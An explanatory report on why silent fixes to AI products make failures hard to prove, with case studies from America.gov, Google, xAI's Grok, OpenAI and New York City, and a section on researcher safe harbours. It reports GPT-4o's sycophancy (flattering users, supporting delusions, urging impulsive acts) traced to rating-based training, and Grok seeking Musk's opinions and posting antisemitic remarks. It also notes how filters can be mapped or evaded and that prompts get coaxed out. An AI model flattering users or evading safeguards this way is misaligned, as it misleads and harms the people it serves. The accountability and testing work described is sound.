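# Holding AI companies to account when their products keep changing

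## Why a failure of an AI product is hard to prove later

Chatbots and most other AI products run as online services on computers that the company controls, so the company can change them at any time, for every user at once, without telling anyone. This makes it hard for journalists, academics and consumer groups to prove that a product gave false or harmful answers, because it may behave differently by the time readers, regulators or a court examine it. An *unannounced change* is any change to a product that its maker has not disclosed. A *silent fix* is an unannounced change that removes or reduces a reported failure.

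A US government website shows how little outsiders may be able to establish about an AI product, even when several newsrooms are watching. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, whose chatbot answers questions about federal services. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Reporters immediately asked it about politics. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, quoted an answer about the 2020 election, which Trump lost to Joe Biden and still claims to have won. The chatbot said federal sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome".

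The chatbot's answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. The AP reporters asked about the election again and got a refusal to take "political questions". They got the same refusal when they asked about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, had also reported the refusals by 3:22 p.m. Washington time. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked in the morning whether grocery prices had come down and got official data showing that they had not. The same question got a refusal in the afternoon, and by evening such questions got answers again. Yet the Democratic lawyer Marc Elias wrote in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* that he asked the chatbot about Trump's attacks on voting that same afternoon and got frank replies.

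The chatbot's answers were no more consistent on Wednesday. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, asked it that question at about 9:15 in the morning and got a refusal. An editor in New Jersey also got a refusal, while a colleague in northwest Arkansas got the result, 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again too. Reporters also got different responses about inflation. On Tuesday, CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale had listed several of the chatbot's corrections, including that Trump had not inherited the worst inflation in history. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relayed that Dale got no answer on that point on Wednesday. Agence France-Presse asked about it the same day and got a flat "No", with the official price index as evidence, according to its report in The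 Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have" changed the chatbot. Headline writers dropped the "appears". Fortune's wrote that the White House had made the chatbot stop, and Raw Story's wrote that it had been "reprogrammed". AFP accurately called the matter unclear, since reporters' only evidence of the cause was the chatbot's answers. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) records that the White House had already replied to Dale on launch day. The White House's later statement to Lotz was much the same, saying that the site "will continue to be updated", which neither confirms nor denies a change to the political answers. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, did not immediately explain the chatbot's guardrails.

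### The parts that can change

A chatbot is made of several components that the operator can change separately, though users see a single product. The times below are approximate.

| Part | What it does | How fast the company can change it | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that make up the model | Months to train a large new model, hours or days for a little extra training, minutes to switch to a model that is ready | A new model name, if the company gives it one |
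| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | Minutes, since it is plain text | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Output filter | Separate software that blocks or replaces certain questions or answers | Minutes for a list of phrases, days or more for a filter that needs training | A refusal, which may look just like the model's own |
| Web search and sources | Pages that the product looks up and passes to the model along with the question | Minutes to add or drop a source; the pages also change on their own | Links, where the product shows them |
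| Routing | Software that decides which of several models answers | Minutes | Usually nothing |
| Settings | Controls on, for instance, the role of chance in the wording, the length of answers, and how long the product stores an answer for reuse | Minutes | Usually nothing |

Several of these could explain the refusals on America.gov. A new line in the system prompt telling the model to avoid politics would be enough, as would a filter that catches questions about elections. The wording of the refusals points slightly towards an instruction in the prompt. Lotz got "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information", followed by a line ruling out political commentary. AFP got "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". A simple filter tends to return one fixed sentence, so this variation looks more like a model rephrasing an instruction.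 But the two reporters asked different questions, and the instruction might have been in place since before the launch.

When Axios asked the chatbot about its instructions, it replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions". Even a fuller reply would have been weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible but wrong account of its instructions. Operators have a good reason to keep guardrails private, because people who know what a filter looks for can word their requests to avoid it. But this secrecy also means that someone reading the refusals cannot tell whether they come from a safety measure or a political one.

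Product names such as "Gemini" and "Grok" each cover many models, so the name alone doesn't identify which one a person used. Even a more exact name is often an *alias*, a stable label such as "latest" that the company can switch from one model to another. A *model snapshot* is a fixed, dated version that a researcher can name and run again if the company keeps it. Snapshots are mostly available through the *API*, the paid channel that programs use to send requests to a model, where a developer can usually write the system prompt and choose some of the settings. The consumer app normally offers only an alias and adds the company's own instructions, filters, search and memory to the model.

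A test through the API is easier for researchers to repeat, but the API is not the product the public uses. A failure that a teenager encountered in an app may not appear in the API at all, and the company can fairly object when someone reports an API result as though app users had seen it. Even a snapshot fixes only the model's weights, and the company can still change a filter that sits in front of them.

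### Different answers with no change at all

A model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token it computes a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call this *sampling*. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the usual formula for its probability is

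*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", is one of the settings in the table. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads them out.

Suppose for simplicity that only two tokens could open the reply to "Who won the 2020 election?" One leads into an answer and the other into a refusal, and the refusal token scores one point lower. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 73% of the time and refuses 27% of the time. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. Because the opening words largely determine what follows, a near-tie over one token can produce two opposite replies. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the top score, small differences in how busy servers do their arithmetic can change which token is picked when the scores are very close.

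David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer of the federal personnel office, gave Lotz this explanation. A politically charged factual question may be on the edge of what the model treats as too political, and the model then answers or refuses "purely probabilistically". With the 73–27 split above, a reporter who asks on Tuesday and again on Wednesday has about a one-in-five chance of getting an answer and then a refusal, even if nobody has changed the product. A pair of screenshots is therefore poor proof that the product changed.

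Answers can also differ for innocent reasons other than chance. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations or adjust to the user's location, language or type of account. Companies run trials in which a random share of users gets a different version for a few days. The wording of a question also matters. On Wednesday morning, an Axios journalist in Jacksonville, Florida, using a private browser window, got one result by asking who won the election and another by asking what federal sources say about who won. Nesting pointed to two other possible causes on America.gov: Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently, and the site may serve stored answers up to two hours old. Stored answers can remain in use after the product changes, so two people asking in the same minute can see the product as it was at different times.

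Still, chance alone doesn't explain the record well. The published accounts of Tuesday morning describe answers, and then the AP, Katz and Legum all reported refusals within hours of one another. If the odds of a refusal had been constant all day, some of the morning's testers should have got one. More likely, somebody changed something during or soon after the launch event, and perhaps changed it back more than once, while trials, routing or stored answers made the timing harder to see. This is still a guess, because reporters asked different questions at different times and had every reason to publish the most striking exchanges. The motive is even less clear. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the variation could be a matter of probability, but that the guardrails might also be tilting the answers towards the politics of Trump or the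 Republicans.

### What a repair takes away

A faulty car brake is easier to prove later than a failure of an AI product. The brake is still in the wreck, the owner or the police hold it, and engineers can take apart thousands of others from the same production line. The old parts still exist after the carmaker improves the design. This contrast is fading, as cars now also receive software updates overnight. A printed error is even better preserved. When the news site NOTUS found false citations in a US government health report, officials corrected the text and later, as The New Republic recounted, stopped marking their changes and deleted the notes on earlier ones. Reporters could still compare an old copy with the new one, because every reader had received the same document.

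A screenshot of a chatbot preserves only one output. The system that produced it stays with the company and may no longer exist after an update. But updates also let companies fix faults quickly. A company that learns at noon that its chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice can stop it the same afternoon, while a carmaker needs a recall that takes months and never reaches every owner. The company should not leave a harmful fault running so that researchers can study it, but a quick repair can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

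To hold a company to account for a failure, people need to know what happened, how often, to whom, why, when the company found out, and whether the fix worked. A repair alone answers none of these questions. Once the product has been repaired, there is a record of what happened only if somebody made one beforehand. What happened in the America.gov case is well documented, with screenshots, exact wording, times and places from several newsrooms.

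Outsiders can measure the *failure rate*, the share of repeated attempts in which the product gives the bad result, only while the fault is live. Reporters covering America.gov published single exchanges, so outsiders cannot now tell whether the site refused one user in ten or nine in ten on Wednesday morning. The operator's logs might show this, and might also show whether refusals varied by region, browser or random trial group. This information will matter more in early 2027, when the site is due to let people complete applications and enrol in programmes such as Medicare. Someone wrongly refused then may lose a benefit and never learn that the site worked for another user.

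If a repair was aimed at the fault, the company knew about the fault by the date of the repair. Complaints, test results and internal messages could show how much earlier it knew, but outsiders can't see them. The White House had replied to Dale about the political answers by late afternoon on 29 September, so it knew of them by then, but the first refusals came earlier. The reason for a failure is even harder to establish, because finding it usually means running the old combination of weights, prompt, filter and settings, and changing one at a time. Only the operator can do that, and only if it kept the old versions.

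After a repair, outsiders can investigate only whether the fix worked, by asking the same questions again. To do this, they need a figure from before the repair and need to know what the fix was for. They had neither for America.gov. When the election answers came back on Wednesday afternoon, an overzealous filter could have been repaired or a deliberate one could have collapsed. The White House's promise of continued updates was compatible with both explanations.

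## How companies fix reported failures, and what they disclose

A company that learns of a failure can, roughly from the narrowest fix to the broadest, block one question, filter a word or topic, edit the system prompt, go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or withdraw the product. The narrow fixes can take minutes but leave the cause in place, while the broad ones usually take longer and often remove things that worked. Withdrawal is the only one of these changes that people outside the company are sure to see.

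### Blocking particular questions

Google appears to have used the narrowest kind of fix in January 2026 on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Early that month, the Guardian reported that the summaries were giving misleading health advice. According to TechSpot, one told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of the right advice. Others listed "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Some of those ranges differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). A person with serious liver disease could conclude from such a list that their results were fine and skip a follow-up appointment.

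On Sunday 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google's AI summaries no longer appeared for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Reworded queries such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) still produced summaries, and that search brought up the same incorrect material, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Several hours later, independent checks found no summary for any of the variations tested, and in several cases the top result was now the Guardian's own article, according to Storyboard18, a business news site. On Tuesday 13 January, the reporter for Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found only ordinary excerpts from web pages for the two original queries.

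A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the company does not comment on individual removals within Search and works on broad improvements. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Google may have seen some of the removals as precautions rather than corrections. But it did not say which examples it accepted as wrong, so someone who had relied on one of them could not find out from Google whether it was wrong.

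Google most likely first blocked the phrases the Guardian had sent it, then widened the block after the newspaper published others that still produced summaries. But Google says that AI Overviews appear only when it has high confidence in their quality, so a summary may come and go without anyone blocking it. Neither Storyboard18 nor Gizmodo reported how many times anyone tried each phrase.

Either way, the fix was narrow. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, and it left up AI Overviews on cancer and mental health that experts had criticised. Gregory's Guardian follow-up, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that the summaries showed no health disclaimer when users first saw the advice.

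Blocking a query leaves almost no trace, because a search page without an AI summary looks the same whether Google removed the summary or never had one. The surviving evidence is what other people wrote at the time, namely press reports and an entry in an international register of AI incidents. That entry, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), is dated 2 January, and its AI-generated summary describes the bad advice only in general terms.

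### Filtering words and labels

A filter stops a word, label or topic wherever it comes up. The best-known example dates from 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that the Google Photos app had automatically labelled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in its training data, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google said it would stop applying the label while it worked on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

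Google announced this block, so it was not a silent fix, but the company did not say how long the block would last or how far it would extend. Wired tested the app in 2018, as Đuđić Kalinin recounts in *There, I fixed it*. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. A Google spokesperson then confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words more recently. In 2023 the New York Times ran a similar test with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and it no longer found baboons or orangutans.

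The two newsrooms used different pictures, so the comparison is inexact. But Google told the Times that it prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google had apparently widened the block between the two tests, and the public learned of it only because reporters checked again. The Times found that Apple's photo app couldn't find gorillas either, except where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment.

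Google's reason is fair. Few people need to search their photos for apes, and a repeat of the 2015 insult would do far more harm than an empty result. But the filter suppresses the label on every photo, whether or not it is correct, so users of the app can't tell whether the underlying software still makes the mistake. There was some evidence that Google's trouble with dark skin went beyond this one label. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites the group's 2020 finding that a Google image-labelling service had tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun".

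Filters also block innocent requests. In August 2026 a user complained that Google Photos would not search their own pictures for "weed" or "cannabis", though the drug was legal where they lived. Searching for "hemp" brought up the same photos, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). Because of gaps like this, outsiders can often work out roughly what a filter covers by trying related words, even if the company never describes it.

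### Editing the system prompt

A new line in the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour on many subjects at once, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A harmless example comes from OpenAI, whose models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onward, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). 9to5Mac explained that OpenAI had rewarded such language in training to create an optional "Nerdy" personality, and that the habit persisted after the option was gone. As part of the fix, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding app, never to talk about goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Users could still bring the habit back, so the instruction had only suppressed it. People outside the company spotted the instruction before OpenAI explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession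 after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

Outsiders can see how a company has edited a system prompt only if they can read the prompt. If it is secret, they can notice only that the answers have changed. Even developers who pay for the API may not see the full prompt. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that GPT-5 returned the current date through the API although he had not supplied it, which suggested that a hidden prompt came before his own.

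Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after a prompt change caused a public failure in May 2025. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For a few hours, the account kept bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics, 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", and The Decoder (2025) noted that it had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The company promised to post its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every change. It also promised to review edits more strictly and to keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized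 modification'*.

The published prompts proved incomplete within two months. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, searched the public files for the cause and settled on two lines, including an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text had never been in the published files. Willison observed that xAI updated the files by hand and urged it to automate the process. xAI said it had found the lines responsible through "multiple ablations", meaning it removed parts of the prompt and watched what changed. Outsiders could not have run the same tests because they did not have those lines.

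The arrangement worked better a week later, when xAI changed the prompts to fix two problems with the new Grok 4. The model had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and when it searched for its own surname, it had found the MechaHitler joke. xAI pointed to the edits on GitHub, and Willison (2025) quoted the new wording. One new line required Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Readers could see when xAI made the change and what it thought the cause was, but only a retest could show whether the fix had worked.

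Few companies publish as much. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI released their system prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies did not. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs the changes, but the log does not cover the API or include the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. SourcePulse's directory page *grok-prompts* still listed xAI's prompt files about a year after their creation, but a listing can't show whether they match the prompts Grok uses.

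### Rolling back and retraining

A rollback replaces a model with an earlier version. This removes everything the latest update introduced, including any improvements, but it can't fix a fault that the earlier version also has.

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it was supporting delusions. OpenAI later gave the dates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

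OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May. Willison (2025) criticised the first as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI used the second to explain what it thought had gone wrong in training. In one stage of training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this addition, together with other changes, had weakened the main score that kept flattery in check.

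The company also admitted that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway because users in a small trial liked it. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company had not announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and it promised to announce even subtle updates from then on.

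OpenAI's account of its faulty ChatGPT update is about as full as any company has given of such a failure. Yet OpenAI published no failure rate for the faulty version or its replacement, perhaps because it had never measured one. It said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many had received harmful replies. Users couldn't check the account because the rollback had removed the faulty version. OpenAI was also under more pressure to explain than most companies are, because so many users had seen the fault.

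Retraining is slower than adding a filter or an instruction, but it changes the model's weights, so it can remove a tendency that those fixes would only hide. It can also introduce new faults. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users came from retraining meant as an improvement. Retraining doesn't necessarily leave a visible trace either. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each involving new training, without changing the product's name.

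### A failure that stayed in place

New York City left a faulty chatbot running for nearly two years after reporters exposed it. The city launched the bot, built on Microsoft's AI service, in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. In March 2024 two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the bot was telling employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, shops that they could refuse cash, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams said the bot would stay up while his staff fixed it (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024; Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press, 2024).

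Within days the city had quietly rewritten the page around the bot to call it "a beta product" and tell people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The reporters also repeated a tenants' lawyer's question about withholding rent, and got two answers very different from the one the lawyer had received. In one, the bot described itself as "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer", which the reporters had never seen it do. They suspected that the city was changing the bot. Chance could explain the different answers, but the bot's new disclaimer suggests that its prompt had been edited.

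Because the bot stayed online, official auditors could test it more than a year later. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the bot refused to answer a question about business rubbish, then answered it in detail when asked again. The bot also failed on a request for summer camps "for kid 5 year old" but handled one for a "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

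The auditors also had the city's internal reports and disputed the city's conclusions from them. The technology office claimed accuracy of over 95%. The auditors recalculated its August 2025 figures using all the questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The two sides disagreed even more about user ratings. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors called that 71% negative, while the office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The office's method in effect counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The 71% could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating.

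The city improved some answers over time and appeared to narrow the range of questions that the bot would take. The bot was gone by 4 February 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city wrote on its page that the "beta test has ended". An employer who had followed the bot's advice on tips would not learn from this notice that the advice was wrong.

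Withdrawing a product is the most thorough fix and the easiest to notice, but it also ends all outside testing. New York's long delay gave reporters, readers and auditors time to establish what was wrong, while exposing business owners to bad legal advice for another 22 months. Gathering good evidence does not justify leaving people exposed for that long.

### The case for fixing quietly

Some of the reasons companies have for fixing a product without announcing it are good, but they have to be weighed against the questions a fix alone leaves unanswered, such as how often the failure happened and whether the fix worked.

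Companies have a strong reason to fix a dangerous fault before explaining it. If Google had waited for its lawyers to approve a statement, its dangerous advice on liver disease would have stayed up longer. But the need for speed only justifies delaying an explanation, not withholding it. OpenAI changed its prompt on a Sunday night and published its first explanation that Tuesday, so the explanation did not slow the repair. On the day of a fix, a company already knows what was reported and when, and can disclose both. If it is still looking for the cause, which may take weeks to find, it can say so.

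Secrecy can also prevent abusers, such as people who want instructions for a weapon, from using the details of a fix as a guide. Software makers sometimes fix security flaws without notice for similar reasons. This justifies withholding exact wording and some details of the cause, but not the date of a fix, the kind of failure or the failure rate before and after, none of which would help anyone get around a filter. It doesn't justify any secrecy about failures on questions about liver tests, where there is no abuse to prevent.

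The volume of changes is a more practical objection. OpenAI combines many small adjustments in each update, and New York's technology office kept changing the data behind its bot. If companies issued a notice for every edit, hardly anyone would read them. Still, Anthropic's log and xAI's GitHub page show that a company can publish a running record of at least its prompt changes. Fixes for reported failures are also easy to tell apart from routine changes, because someone at the company has read the report and decided how to respond. Google had clinicians review the Guardian's examples, and it could have published their conclusions, including which answers they thought were wrong.

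Fixing a reported failure does nothing for people who have already acted on the bad answer, and it doesn't tell them that they were affected. It also leaves open why the failure happened, and a company that hasn't dealt with the cause may repeat it in another product. Some people would still say that the fix is the accountability reporters and campaigners want, because removing a summary helps the next patient who searches for a liver test more than any explanation would. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, welcomed Google's removals but warned that the wider problem remained.

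In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that the top Google result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. Soon afterwards such sites quietly disappeared from the results. The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020) describes how, eight years later, two reporters entered the same phrase in Google's tool for choosing advertising keywords. Most of the tool's suggestions were pornographic, while it made no suggestions for "White girls". Google removed those terms as well and said it was looking into how to stop this from happening again.

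## Permission to test: terms of service and protection for researchers

Anyone who wants to recheck a failure, as The Markup's reporters did with Google's keyword tool, needs access to the product, and the company decides who gets it. People who open an account accept the company's terms, which often forbid what a careful tester has to do, such as collecting answers automatically or trying to provoke a harmful one.

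### What a tester risks

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual ChatGPT accounts outside Europe, users may not "automatically or programmatically extract" answers, try to discover the service's "underlying components", or bypass its safety measures. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain much the same bans. Because of the ban on automated extraction, a reporter who wants 200 answers from the ChatGPT app has to collect them by hand. The ban on discovering components could cover coaxing a chatbot into revealing its system prompt. Users must also register with accurate information, so a reporter who poses as a 14-year-old to test the protections for teenagers breaks the terms.

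OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are a separate set of rules that covers all of the company's products, including the API. The version in force since 20 November 2026 bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in a list that also includes terrorism and weapons development. It doesn't define either phrase. Read literally, the ban on unsolicited safety testing covers a reporter who asks ChatGPT the same medical question 50 times to see how often the answer is dangerous. Yet a later clause, on training rival models, allows people to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". A newsroom could argue that its test was an evaluation, though OpenAI could reply that the test was still unsolicited.

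OpenAI has a reason to word its terms broadly, because someone who asks for bomb-making instructions to test whether the model refuses looks, to the company, just like someone who wants to make a bomb. But the same wording lets the company act against a tester merely for getting an embarrassing result.

The most likely penalty is a suspended account. OpenAI can suspend anyone who breaks its rules or whose use "could cause risk or harm" to the company or others, though users can appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. It describes the case of an artist whose tests showed that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the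 artist's account without warning. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open.

Lawsuits are less likely but more expensive. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. How either law applies to someone typing prompts is unsettled. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking, and other newsrooms will have noticed. An organisation that uses ChatGPT also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over that use.

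### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith under stated rules. Software companies have long made this promise to people who look for security holes. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies extend it to people who test models for any bad behaviour, including behaviour that the companies' usage policies forbid people to provoke.

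The legal half of the proposal is a promise by the company not to sue testers. The company would treat their research as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under the copyright law, and waive its own terms as far as the research required. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Unlike Meta and Anthropic under their policies at the time, the company would not be the sole judge of whether testers acted in good faith. Its promise could not bind prosecutors, so the proposal also calls for government guidelines or laws on criminal liability.

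Researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them, so the technical half of the proposal deals with suspensions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

The researchers also compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection, several of the researchers wrote a year later in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Where safe harbours existed, they mostly covered conventional security problems such as account break-ins. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney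 had an appeals process. After reading an early draft, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety, but its limits remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the rules would have no protection. This works for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because a company may have minutes to decide whether to cut off a user who is asking about nerve agents. Approving researchers in advance solves that problem, but then somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher, and a freelance journalist following a tip on a deadline is unlikely to have been approved.

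### What has changed since

In March 2025 a larger group of 34 authors, some of whom worked at Google and Microsoft, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper repeats the call for a safe harbour and adds a process for handling what testers find, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Testers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, for bad answers, how often they appear. A new coordination centre would pass the report to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often turns up in others. The centre would also set the delay before publication.

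Many AI companies had a process for reporting security flaws, but few had one that covered bad answers, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers took 264 AI vendors from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's rules on reporting flaws, both on its own site and on platforms that run *bug bounties*, or rewards for reports. They found that 36% of the vendors had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI problems.

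Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some kind of safe harbour, against 18% of the rest. Overall, roughly one vendor in five offered one. Even then, the protection might not cover the kind of failure that reporters usually find. Vendors almost always accepted reports of one customer seeing another's data. But of the 11 that mentioned *jailbreaks*, wordings that get a model to ignore its safety rules, only three accepted reports of them. Ten of the 22 that mentioned harmful output accepted reports of it, as did one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations, or invented facts. These numbers are small, but fewer than half of the vendors accepted reports in each of these three categories.

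The vendors' reasons are partly technical. Google told testers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That rule makes sense for security teams, which need to reproduce a flaw before fixing it, but it works badly for chatbots because a dangerous answer that appears one time in 20 can still reach many people.

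On 20 January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. Adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidelines, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. These rules meet the main legal demands of the 2024 proposal.

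HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbour. Its announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors and others as customers, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no adopters either, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic generally control outside testing more tightly. Testers can check whether a company has adopted the safe harbour by looking for a badge on its HackerOne page. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI one.

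The AI safe harbour also has gaps. Adopting it doesn't widen the list of products a company lets people test. It applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls, so New York City could not have used it to authorise tests of the Microsoft service behind its chatbot. The announcement doesn't commit adopters to keeping a tester's account open. The safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors either. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not charge good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

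### What the companies' own programmes offer

OpenAI's main programme for outside researchers gives them API credits but no extra permission to test. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants get up to $1,000 of credits and must still follow the usage policies. The FAQ tells anyone suspended because of their research to appeal like other users. People at universities and other research organisations can apply, as can nonprofits that do research. The rules don't mention journalists. A nonprofit newsroom with a research team might qualify, but a commercial newspaper probably would not.

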